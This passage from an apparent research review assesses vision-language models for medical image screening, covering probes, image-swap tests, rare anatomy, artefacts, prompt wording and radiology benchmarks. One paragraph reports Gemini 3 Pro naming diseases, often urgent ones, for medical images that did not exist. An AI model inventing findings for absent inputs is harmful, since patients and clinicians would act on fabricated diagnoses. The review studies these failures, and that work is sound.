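The main weakness of this account is that it rests on edited images. Zhou also tested Qwen on 140 unedited photographs, all containing a worker and an excavator, half with a worker inside the operating radius. Qwen's sensitivity was 93% and its specificity 11%, and its score was barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56). But the distance probe also failed on these photographs, with an AUROC of 0.52. Zhou argues that the probe was trained on scenes with a single, fully visible worker and could not handle crowds and partly hidden people. That is plausible, but it is also possible that Qwen does not encode the distance properly in ordinary scenes, which would be a relation failure. Zhou's conclusion that adding spatial capacity is unlikely to help therefore seems too strong for real sites.

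### Missed findings can have the same cause

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and other open models whether 864 chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Half did, and radiologists had outlined each one. Qwen answered no every time, even for the 144 largest pneumothoraces, and so did HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model built on it. Qwen had called most building scenes hazardous, so its learned prior evidently depends on the question. This may also explain GPT-4o's opposite errors on wrist and chest X-rays.

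Probes on the same X-rays detected the pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.75 for HuatuoGPT. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the models represent the finding internally but suppress it at the output. This is probably only part of the explanation. Lingshu-7B, another medical model built on Qwen, detected 86% of the cases, with false alarms on 25% of the normal X-rays, and its probe scored 0.85. The failing models therefore had a weaker internal signal as well as a bad threshold. Some of the signal may also come from chest drains rather than the pneumothorax. In a second X-ray collection, many patients already had a drain, and the probes did much worse on the few who didn't. The radiologists' outlines confirm a pneumothorax but don't rule out a drain in the same image.

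Increasing model size did not solve the problem in the Qwen2.5-VL family. The 72-billion-parameter version found 19 of 432 cases in the second collection. Lingshu's result suggests that the right fine-tuning can solve it, but HuatuoGPT also had medical fine-tuning and found none of the cases.

Other errors do look like failures to see a feature or to judge where structures lie relative to each other. *MedProb* (2026), which uses probes to answer medical questions, describes tasks where both the probe and the written answer fail, such as telling whether a lesion has a bright rim. Adjusting the output cannot recover information that the model has not encoded. *Your other Left!* (2025) tested GPT-4o and three open models on the relative positions of structures in medical images, and all four failed. Markers placed on the structures helped only moderately. The researchers attribute many of the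 errors to the models' reliance on standard anatomy, which would mislead most when a patient's anatomy is unusual.

Outside medicine, *STATUS Bench* (2025), which tests whether models recognise the state of an object, again suggests that the failure occurs at the output. In 74% of its test cases, Qwen2.5-VL preserved the relevant visual difference up to the layer just before the output. All three kinds of failure probably occur, and their proportions depend on the task and the model.

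### Good ranking with a useless threshold

The mismatch between scores and answers is visible without probing. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, Erickson and Salehi (2026) had open models answer radiology questions with a single letter and recorded the probability of each option's letter. One task was to grade the blur from patient movement on 436 brain MRI scans as "none or minimal", "moderate" or "severe". Of the five models, MedGemma 1.5 4B ranked the scans best (AUROC 0.821), but it answered "severe" for 93% of them, while experts rated 45% severe. The other four models answered "none or minimal" for at least 95% of the scans.

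A model can rank scans correctly and still mislabel some of them. AUROC compares the probability of one option across scans, while the model's answer depends on which option is most probable for a single scan. Suppose a model gives "severe" a probability of 0.95 on a badly blurred scan and 0.60 on a sharp one. The ranking is correct, but the model labels both scans severe, which is wrong for the sharp one.

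Another task was to identify which of four types of MRI a scan was. Qwen3.8-27B had an AUROC of 0.989 but never chose FLAIR, one of the four types, and was right only 61.5% of the time. Clef, a version of the same model fine-tuned to return a probability for every option at once, ranked the images equally well and was right 88.8% of the time.

On tasks closer to screening, Qwen3.8-27B answered yes far too often. It answered yes to 65% of questions about tubes and catheters on chest X-rays, when the correct share was 13%, and to 88% of questions about findings on chest CT, when the correct share was 17%. The method probably inflated the CT figure, because Erickson and Salehi sent about 48 slices per scan separately and kept the highest probability, so an error on one slice could produce a false alarm. The X-ray task had no such step. Clef answered yes too rarely on the X-rays. It did so for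 only 3% of the questions and never for any of the five rarest labels, so it would have missed every case of those five, even though it was the best-calibrated model on that task.

Erickson and Salehi recommend setting thresholds on a few hundred labelled local cases per task. That would help only where a model ranks cases well. Qwen3.8-27B and Clef ranked lung nodules on CT slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.43 to 0.44), and all five models were close to chance at judging whether a central venous catheter was correctly placed. No threshold can turn such scores into a useful test. These may be perception failures, although only a probe could show whether the information exists inside the model.

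### Does the answer depend on the image at all?

If a prior is strong enough, a model can answer without using the image. Removing the image and measuring how far accuracy falls is one way to test for this, but the result is hard to interpret. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced X-rays with random noise. Three of the models they tested then answered no to every question about a finding, except those they declined, so their accuracy on noise reflected how many of the correct answers were no.

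Lotfinia and colleagues preferred to swap one patient's X-ray for another's. Their June 2026 audit put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight open systems, two of which received only the text. It uses four measures, all based on questions the system had first answered correctly:

- The unrelated-image answer rate is the share of answers that stay the same when the new X-ray has the same label, for example when both show pneumonia.
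- The opposite-label flip rate is the share that change when the new X-ray has the opposite label.
- The swap specificity premium is the flip rate minus the share of answers that change under a same-label swap. It equals Youden's J for the answers to the replacement X-rays, so a system that ignores the image scores zero.
- The causal grounding rate is the share of answers that change when a black rectangle covers the region a radiologist marked as showing the finding.

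| System | Same after same-label swap | Changed after opposite-label swap | Premium (points) | Changed when region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 | 29.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 | 17.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 | 40.0% (25 answers) |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Image-only classifier | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 | 6.3% |

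LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed, so it was reacting to something other than the finding. The other three vision-language models used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same after a swap that should have reversed them.

Ordinary accuracy scores hid much of this. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med and Mistral. It scored 91.8% on a subset where every finding was present, so always answering yes would have scored 100%.

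Two radiologists also read 200 of the X-rays, half with the finding in question and half without. They were right 86% and 82% of the time, compared with 50% to 73% for the eight systems. False alarms accounted for much of the gap, since even the systems that used the image answered yes for 40% to 49% of the X-rays without the finding. On a separate set of 80 X-rays that all had the finding, LLaVA-Med scored 100%, while three radiologists scored 59% to 81%. Because that set had no normal X-rays, it could not measure false alarms, so the scores do not show that LLaVA-Med reads X-rays better than radiologists.

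The radiologists' results also show that the covered-region test must be interpreted with care. Covering the marked region changed 38% of one reader's correct answers but only 13% of the other's, and the three vision-language models that used the image fell in between. Evidence often remains outside the rectangle, and one reader considered only half of the rectangles accurate. The image-only classifier had the highest swap premium but almost the lowest grounding rate, which is another reason to trust the swaps more than the covered-region test.

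A question's wording can also suggest its answer. For instance, the name of a surgical instrument suggests what the surgeon is doing with it. *SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paired questions that name the instrument with versions that identify it another way, such as with a red box. Without any training on the task, three of four models scored 0.4 to 3.4 percentage points lower on the versions without names, and the fourth scored slightly higher. All four were right less than 30% of the time even with the names, so this is weak evidence that zero-shot models rely on them.

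The effect was much larger after fine-tuning on questions that included instrument names. On questions about the surgeon's action, one fine-tuned model scored 79.4 with the image and 72.6 without it, but only 29.7 with the image but no instrument name. Shin and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to answer from the text. The similar scores with and without the image support this interpretation. The fall to 29.7 is harder to interpret because the model was never trained on questions worded that way.

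In pathology, many models rely almost entirely on the text of the question. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested published models on microscope slides, using questions whose answers general-purpose models had failed to guess from the text. SlideChat scored 44.7% with the slide and 41.0% with a blank image, and WSI-LLaVA scored 46.6% and 43.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix this by training a model on pairs of slides from patients with the same type of cancer but opposite findings, such as tissue death present in one and absent in the other. The training rewards the model for making each answer more probable on the slide where it is true than on the other. Because the question is the same for both slides, the model cannot get the reward by relying on the question alone. The trained model scored 67.4% with the slide and 57.8% with a blank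 image. The gain from seeing the slide roughly tripled, to almost 10 points, but most of the accuracy still came from the question.

### What is known about the leading closed models

For closed commercial models, the evidence is only behavioural and comes from models about a year old. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models questions from six standard image and video tests without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. On a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 was right 44% of the time without the images and 61.5% with them. This shows that the models can work out many of the answers from the questions alone, but not that they ignore an image when they have one, which Asadi and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming.

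In another experiment, more directly relevant to false alarms, they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that did not exist, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and heart tracings. It named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or pointed out that there was no image. Melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were among the most common diagnoses. A screening service could therefore report an urgent positive for an image that failed to upload.

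These results don't show whether a closed model encodes a finding and then gives an answer that contradicts it. Probes need access to activations, which developers of closed models do not give to outside researchers. The probes in the construction and pneumothorax studies also covered only models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the leading models of December 2026 fail in the same way. Part of Zhou's method would still work on them. It compares how often a model answers HAZARD when the worker is absent, far away or near, which requires only the model's written answers.

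## Do they hold up on unusual cases, poor images and reworded prompts?

If a learned prior can outweigh what an image shows, a model should do worst on people whose bodies differ from the norm. A poor image should also reduce accuracy, because it gives the model less evidence to weigh against the prior. Tests on models from 2024 and 2025 largely support these predictions. They also show that some models change many of their answers when a user rewords the question without changing its meaning.

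### Unusual anatomy

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real images of rare anatomy. Its benchmark, AdversarialAnatomyBench, has 200 images of seven kinds, including X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, and photographs. Half show a rare variant, such as an extra finger, a heart that points to the patient's right, or two kidneys fused into one. The other half show typical anatomy of the same body parts, and the researchers asked the same questions about both. Most of the questions ask for a count, so they need little medical knowledge.

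Across 25 models, mean accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on the variants. Three medical students with little radiology experience answered the same questions, and their accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 83.0%, so most of the variants were easy to see. The last column of the table gives the share of unusual images for which models gave the answer that would be correct for typical anatomy.

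| | Typical anatomy | Unusual anatomy | Answered as if typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 37.0% | 41.2% |

Most of the wrong answers described typical anatomy. When a patient had a single fused kidney, the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. When a patient had extra fingers or toes, the models counted five in 74% of cases.

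A model's score on typical anatomy was a poor predictor of its score on anatomical variants. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on typical anatomy but got only a quarter of the variants right. Gemma 3 4B scored just seven points lower on variants, but only because it was poor at both. MedGemma 4B, which has the same architecture plus medical training, scored 26 points higher than Gemma on typical anatomy but four points lower on variants. The medical training seems to have helped it recognize typical anatomy but not detect variants.

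An ordinary test would barely show this problem. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, the most common form of fused kidney. If GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 43.9% for those people only, its overall accuracy would drop by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Mayer and colleagues tried several remedies. Model size made almost no difference, with Qwen3-VL scoring 25.0% on the variants at 2 billion parameters and 25.9% at 235 billion. Telling the models that the image might show a rare case or non-standard anatomy raised the scores of seven of the eight models by 4 to 14 points but lowered GLM-4.5V's by 6. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised its accuracy on typical images by about 6 points but left its accuracy on the variants at 43%. When allowed to answer "Unsure", the models did so for only 2.5% of the unusual images on average.

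In another experiment, the prompt stated that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, gave the answer that such anatomy would imply, and instructed the model to answer differently only if it saw direct evidence. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on the unusual images, where the suggested answer was correct, and fell from 80% to 42% on the typical images, where it was wrong. The rise proves little because the prompt gave the answer away. The fall is more worrying because it suggests that a mistaken note on a referral form could mislead a model about a typical image.

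A screening programme would rarely know which variant to warn the model about, so it is more realistic to ask whether anything in the image looks atypical. When asked this, most of the models flagged the majority of the typical images as well as the majority of the unusual ones. Some of the typical images may have contained other abnormalities, so some of those flags may not have been false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 99 of the 100 unusual images, but its explanation named the actual variant in only about a third of them.

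Questions about treatment reversed the pattern. For 70 images, Mayer and colleagues offered a routine option, which was right for typical anatomy, and a cautious one, which was right for the variant. In one question, the choice was whether a single neonatal team would be enough for a delivery, given an ultrasound scan of the pregnancy. The models mostly chose the cautious option whatever the image showed. GPT-5 was right for 88.6% of the unusual images and 22.9% of the typical ones. As a screening test for unusual anatomy, it would have a sensitivity of 0.89, a specificity of 0.23 and a Youden's J of only 0.12. Llama 4 Maverick's J was slightly below zero.

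The benchmark spreads 100 unusual images over 34 questions, so it is better evidence that models fail than of how often each failure occurs. GPT-5 got every unusual image wrong on 16 questions, but some of those questions had only a few images. All the images come from public sources, so some models may have trained on them, which would, if anything, have raised their scores. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that miscounting kidneys doesn't prove a model would do worse on clinical tasks involving such patients.

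### Noisy, blurred and cropped images

Mayer and colleagues found the same gap between typical and unusual anatomy after they lowered the resolution and contrast of every image and added noise. Their benchmark doesn't measure how much poor image quality affects disease detection, but Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) studied this directly in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*. Artefacts are distortions caused by, for example, patient movement or equipment limitations.

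The team used software to add five kinds of artefact (noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation) to brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Each type of scan had 100 normal and 100 diseased images. Weak artefacts left an image readable, while strong ones were meant to make it impossible to judge. The team tested GPT-4o, two 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 11B, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type medical model.

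Even on clean images, the models did only moderately well. Their mean accuracy was 0.645 on MRI, 0.604 on X-rays and 0.602 on OCT, where calling every image normal would have scored 0.5. Weak artefacts lowered accuracy by 3.3% on MRI, 10.5% on X-rays and 9.1% on OCT, in relative terms. X-ray accuracy therefore fell to about 0.54, which removed more than half of the models' small advantage over that baseline.

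Individual results varied much more than these averages suggest. Noise lowered accuracy the most, especially on X-rays, where BiomedCLIP's accuracy fell from 0.760 to 0.466. But some artefacts seemed to help. Cropping raised the October 2024 Claude model's accuracy on brain MRI by 13.3%, to 0.739, and uneven brightness raised GPT-4o's by 8.9%.

A model can become more accurate but worse for screening. On brain MRI, adding noise to the scans raised BiomedCLIP's accuracy from 0.770 to 0.801 but lowered its sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.78. Out of 100 tumours, it missed about 22 instead of 5. Its accuracy rose only because false alarms on the 100 normal scans fell from about 41 to 18.

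Software can only approximate the image faults that occur in a clinic. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review about language models, warns that data used to test robustness don't always match routine clinical data. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also testing the models on retinal photographs with real defects, using 50 healthy eyes and 50 with diabetic retinopathy at each level of quality. Most models were less accurate on slightly defective photographs than on clear ones. MedGemma's accuracy was 41% lower and its specificity 77.5% lower. The Claude models became more sensitive but not more accurate, probably because they mistook artefacts for lesions.

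When an image is unreadable, a safe system should report that and leave the case to a person. The models rarely did this, flagging poor quality on average in 19.4% of the strongly distorted MRI scans, 12.8% of the OCT scans and 11.5% of the X-rays. The type of artefact made a large difference. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of MRI scans with strong noise but none of the rotated ones. Rotation destroys little of an image, so counting rotated scans as unreadable probably makes the averages too low.

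The required answer format also affected whether a model reported a bad image. The October 2024 version of Claude flagged 62.9% of the very noisy MRI scans when it could answer freely, but only 5.1% when the prompt required structured output. An automated screening service would probably want structured output, so it may need a separate check of image quality. On chest X-rays with weak motion artefacts, however, GPT-4o's sensitivity was higher with structured output (0.81) than with free-form, step-by-step reasoning (0.33).

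### Altered exam questions and swapped images

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) altered medical exam questions in *The Illusion of Readiness* to test how much six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, rely on the image. This paper appears to be the preprint of *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. The scores below are from the preprint and may differ from those in the journal.

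Several of the tests used 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Clinicians had agreed that answering them properly required the image. Guessing would score 20%. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

| Change to the answer options | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| New order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

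GPT-5 did much better than guessing when Gu and colleagues withheld the image, but its accuracy fell to chance when they also replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones. Its advantage must have come largely from the original set of options. It may have memorised some of the questions, many of which are online, or learned which answers tend to appear with which alternatives. With the image, the same replacement raised its accuracy to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out. A multiple-choice score therefore depends heavily on how plausible the wrong answers are, and a screening model usually has no list of options to choose from.

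GPT-4o, by contrast, scored only 3.4% without the images because it often declined to answer. This was the worst score on the test, but a screening service should prefer a model that declines to answer over one that guesses confidently about a missing image.

The test closest to screening resembles Lotfinia's chest X-ray swaps. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers, though they accept that some of the new images may have been harder to read. Their interpretation seems too harsh, because the models still answered correctly with the new images about half the time, far more often than they would by guessing. The better models in Lotfinia's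 test did about as well.

Another objection is that the models were already old when the journal paper appeared. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and GPT-5 from August 2025, and OpenAI had released newer models by June 2026. Gu and colleagues report that newer generations performed modestly better on their tests than older ones. The methods are less likely to go out of date than the scores, since anyone can repeat the image swaps on a new model.

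### Reworded prompts

Reordering the options changed GPT-5's accuracy by less than five points when it had the image. The order can matter far more for small models. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, April 2026) compared two general models, LLaVA and Gemma, with their medical counterparts, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. All four have 4 to 7 billion parameters. The team asked about each condition in six ways, using 100 images per condition, half of them positive.

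On chest X-rays, MedGemma was right 56% of the time when the options were "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia" and 75% of the time when the team reversed them. Because half of the X-rays showed pneumonia, each model's missed cases and false alarms can be calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores. The table shows how many of the 50 pneumonia cases each model found, followed by how many of the 50 X-rays without pneumonia it wrongly flagged.

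| Wording | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| A) Pneumonia, B) No pneumonia | 6 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| A) No pneumonia, B) Pneumonia | 25 / 0 | about 39 / 29 | 0 / 0 |
| Does the image contain pneumonia? | 22 / 0 | 26 / 12 | 50 / 50 |
| The same question with a list of signs | 27 / 1 | 8 / 3 | 50 / 50 |

Reversing the answer options raised MedGemma's sensitivity from 12% to 50% without adding any false alarms. LLaVA never chose pneumonia when it was option A but chose it for about two-thirds of the X-rays when it was option B, so both the answer's position and the image probably affected its choice. LLaVA-Med answered that no X-ray showed pneumonia when it had two options, and that every X-ray did when the question was direct. Its accuracy was 50% both times, so accuracy alone did not reveal the change.

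Adding a list of signs to the direct question also had mixed effects. MedGemma found five more cases, while LLaVA found 18 fewer. A hospital can't assume that a more detailed prompt works better, or that a prompt that suits one model will suit another.

Wording also affected whether the models answered at all. When McLaughlin and colleagues left out the instruction to answer in one word, LLaVA gave no clear answer to 72% of the questions across the four conditions, and MedGemma gave none to 38%. With the instruction, the figures were 0% and 1%. Gemma often refused even with the instruction. Asked directly whether an X-ray contained pneumonia, it gave no clear answer for 84 of the 100 images.

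The models and samples were small, and the pneumonia test was easier than real screening because its negative X-rays had no findings of any kind. But the differences between wordings are hard to attribute to chance, since every prompt used the same 100 images.

### Averaging over several prompts

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, measured how much rewording a prompt changes the score behind a model's answer and tested a way to limit this effect. They studied content moderation, so their figures don't apply to medicine, but the method would work for any yes-or-no question where the user has access to token probabilities.

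They wrote 15 prompts that all asked whether the content was unsafe and required an answer beginning with U for unsafe or S for safe. For each prompt, the score p is the probability of U after a softmax over the two letters, as in CheXzero's comparison of "atelectasis" with "no atelectasis". Each case ends up with 15 values of p. Their mean is μ, and the cross-prompt standard deviation measures how widely they spread around it:

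σ = √[((p₁ − μ)² + … + (p₁₅ − μ)²) ÷ 15]

σ would be zero if wording made no difference. Across seven open models and two test sets, it averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, enough to move many scores across a threshold of 0.5. Most of the variation came from paraphrasing, and only 13% came from differences between groups of prompts that allowed different answer formats.

Cases with widely spread scores were also more likely to be wrong. Weng and colleagues sorted the images in the UnsafeBench test set by σ. Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 16.6% of images in the tenth with the smallest spread and 45.8% in the tenth with the largest. Some prompts also made a model rank cases poorly. Gemma 3 12B's AUROC on UnsafeBench ranged from 0.351, which is worse than chance, to 0.805, depending only on the prompt.

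The remedy is to run all 15 prompts and use μ as the score, which needs no labelled cases. Weng and colleagues judged it mainly by negative log-likelihood, a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, averaged over all cases. Confident mistakes receive large penalties. Suppose an image is unsafe and two prompts give it scores of 0.99 and 0.01. The penalties are 0.01 and 4.61, which average 2.31, while the penalty for the mean score of 0.5 is only 0.69. The penalty for a mean score never exceeds the average of the separate penalties, because the negative logarithm is convex.

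In practice, averaging did better than this guarantee. In 13 of the 14 combinations of model and test set, it had a lower penalty than the best of the 15 prompts, even though Weng and colleagues picked that prompt with hindsight. For Qwen3-VL-8B on UnsafeBench, the penalty fell from 1.61 with a prompt chosen at random to 0.62 with the mean. Averaging all 15 prompts takes 15 queries per case instead of one, but a typical set of three achieved 60% of the improvement, and a typical set of five 76%. The advantage over a single selected prompt mostly remained when the researchers reweighted the data so that only 5% of cases were unsafe, which is closer to screening conditions.

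These gains are less impressive when compared with giving every case a score of 0.5, which produces a penalty of 0.69. The median prompt did worse than that in every combination of model and test set. With averaging, the penalty across the seven models was 0.62 on UnsafeBench but 0.74 on the second test set, HoliSafe-Bench, which is still worse than a constant 0.5. Averaging also did little to improve discrimination, and its AUROC was higher than the median prompt's in only 9 of the 14 combinations. It mainly reduces overconfidence and protects against an unlucky choice of prompt.

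Labelled cases offer an alternative that needs fewer queries. Weng and colleagues used 8,109 labelled images from UnsafeBench to choose one prompt and a formula for correcting scores for each model. They fitted a similar correction to the averaged scores. On new images from UnsafeBench, the single prompt had the lower penalty, 0.546 compared with 0.566, and needed one query instead of 15. On HoliSafe-Bench, without further adjustment, the average had the lower penalty, 0.651 compared with 0.680. A clinic with labelled images like those it will screen could therefore reasonably use one well-chosen prompt, while averaging looks safer if the images may differ.

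Neither method kept false alarms at the intended level on the second test set, HoliSafe-Bench. Weng and colleagues set thresholds that allowed false alarms on at most 5% of the safe training images, but the corrected average wrongly flagged 17.4% of the safe cases in HoliSafe-Bench, and the corrected single prompt wrongly flagged 19.5%. If the average had the same false alarm rate in a programme that screened 10,000 people for a condition that 1% of them have, it would produce about 1,720 false alarms instead of the planned limit of 495.

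## Have newer models closed the gap, and do they know when they are wrong?

Newer models have narrowed the gap with radiologists on difficult diagnostic cases, but their results vary widely between tasks, and many still give wrong diagnoses with high confidence. The implications for screening are unknown. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published screening results for the strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

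### Radiology's Last Exam

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India has tested successive models on difficult radiology cases, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave five models 50 cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Each case was a single image with no clinical history, and the prompt asked for the most specific diagnosis. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point. Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees took the same test.

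In November 2025, the lab repeated the test with a new Google model. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported that the model scored 51% in a single run through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface.

| Reader | Tested | Score on the 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
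| Board-certified radiologists | 2025 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | 51% to 57% |
| Radiology trainees | 2025 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |

The increase from 30% to at least 51% took just over three months. In one case, Gemini 3.0 Pro identified acute appendicitis, which GPT-5 had mistaken for one stretch of bowel sliding into another.

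The claim that Gemini overtook the trainees is less certain. Gemini scored 51%, only three points out of 50 ahead of the trainees' 45%, and that 45% doesn't match the September paper's own breakdown by type of scan. There, the trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which works out at about 56% overall. The same calculation for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matches their published totals, so the problem seems to be in the human scores. If 56% is correct, Gemini had only roughly matched the trainees.

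Giving GPT-5 more time to reason made almost no difference. Through the programming interface, it scored 25% at low effort and 26% at high effort, which took six times as long. Extra reasoning is unlikely to help much if the model has misread the image. In one case, GPT-5 missed a bulge in the ureter where it enters the bladder, reported cysts in two normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In another, it listed abnormal signs on a chest X-ray but concluded that the X-ray was normal.

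The lab released a second version of the test in mid-2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models and came close to the panel of radiologists. The same model had trailed radiologists by at least 26 percentage points on the first set of cases, so the change of test probably explains much of the narrowing. The new cases may have been harder for people, and the new rules allowed "I don't know" as an answer, which lowers a careful reader's raw accuracy.

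Neither version measures screening performance. Datta and colleagues chose hard cases with a definite diagnosis, and they acknowledge that this limits how far the results apply to routine practice. A model that fails to name a rare brain malformation might still be good at spotting common cancers. The test also gives no false-alarm rate for normal images, so it would not show whether a model that names rare diseases correctly would also flag thousands of healthy people.

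### Rankings that change with the organ

A larger test of slightly older models shows that one score can be a poor predictor of another. In *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) built software that turns a hospital's private radiology reports into multiple-choice questions, so that no model can have seen the questions in training. They produced 33,870 questions about 2,509 cancer cases and tested five models without giving them examples. Some questions followed standard reporting forms, and a language model wrote the others from the text of the reports.

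Accuracy ranged from 28% to 81%, and no model was best on every task. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma led on liver CT but scored only about 47% on brain MRI, below every general-purpose model. Qwen3-VL-30B led on the form-based questions about lung CT but was at chance level on liver MRI. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, led on liver MRI and brain MRI, and its 81% on report-based brain questions was the highest score in the study.

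That 81% is poor evidence that Claude can read brain scans, because it scored about the same when Liu and colleagues replaced the scans with a blank image. On the form-based lung questions, removing the image raised its accuracy from 56% to 73%. Other results depended on the image. Without it, MedGemma lost 29 percentage points on report-based questions about liver CT, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, lost 12 to 16 points on liver MRI.

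The image format may explain part of this. Liu and colleagues tiled 144 slices of each scan into one picture, which left each slice at most about 128 pixels wide. If a slice covers 38 cm of the body, one pixel covers about 3 mm, and a 6 mm nodule is two pixels across. Liu and colleagues argue that the format can't be the whole explanation, since MedGemma got useful information from liver scans in the same format. That is a fair point about the liver, but small lung findings could still have been lost.

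The models were worst at judging size and severity. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on the size of liver lesions on CT was only 9 percentage points above chance, compared with 49 points for findings around the lung. Liu and colleagues conclude that recognising whether a finding is present is largely within reach. That seems too generous, at least for the lung, because the two leading closed models answered the lung questions about as well or better without the scans. Every patient also had confirmed cancer, so the study can't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm in a healthy person.

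### The models of late 2026

The closest available evidence on the newest models concerns skin cancer. *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in October on 200 skin lesions, each shown in an ordinary close-up and a magnified photograph. Half were cancers or precancerous patches, and half were harmless moles or warty growths. Biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis.

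The two models chose the right diagnosis from six options for 84 and 85 of the lesions, or 42% each. For comparison, Lynch fine-tuned Inception v3, the network Haupt and colleagues used for wrist fractures, on public skin images for about 20 minutes. It was right for 125 lesions, or 62%. With specialised training, an old, simple network still did much better than general models from autumn 2026.

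The 42% doesn't show how many cancers the models would have missed. If a model mistakes a melanoma for another skin cancer, its answer is wrong but the patient still gets a referral. But some errors were dangerous. Both models classified an invasive melanoma on an ear as a harmless growth and indicated that the patient could be discharged. The harmless lesions were also harder to classify than most in a screening programme would be, since a clinician had been worried enough to have each one biopsied.

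Visual perception remains a weak point outside medicine too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark published on November 24, tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text, a pattern also seen with GPT-5 on the radiology cases.

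These tasks are not a fair sample of everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues looked for simple ones where a failure would be surprising. Still, consistency matters in screening, where a model makes the same kind of judgement thousands of times.

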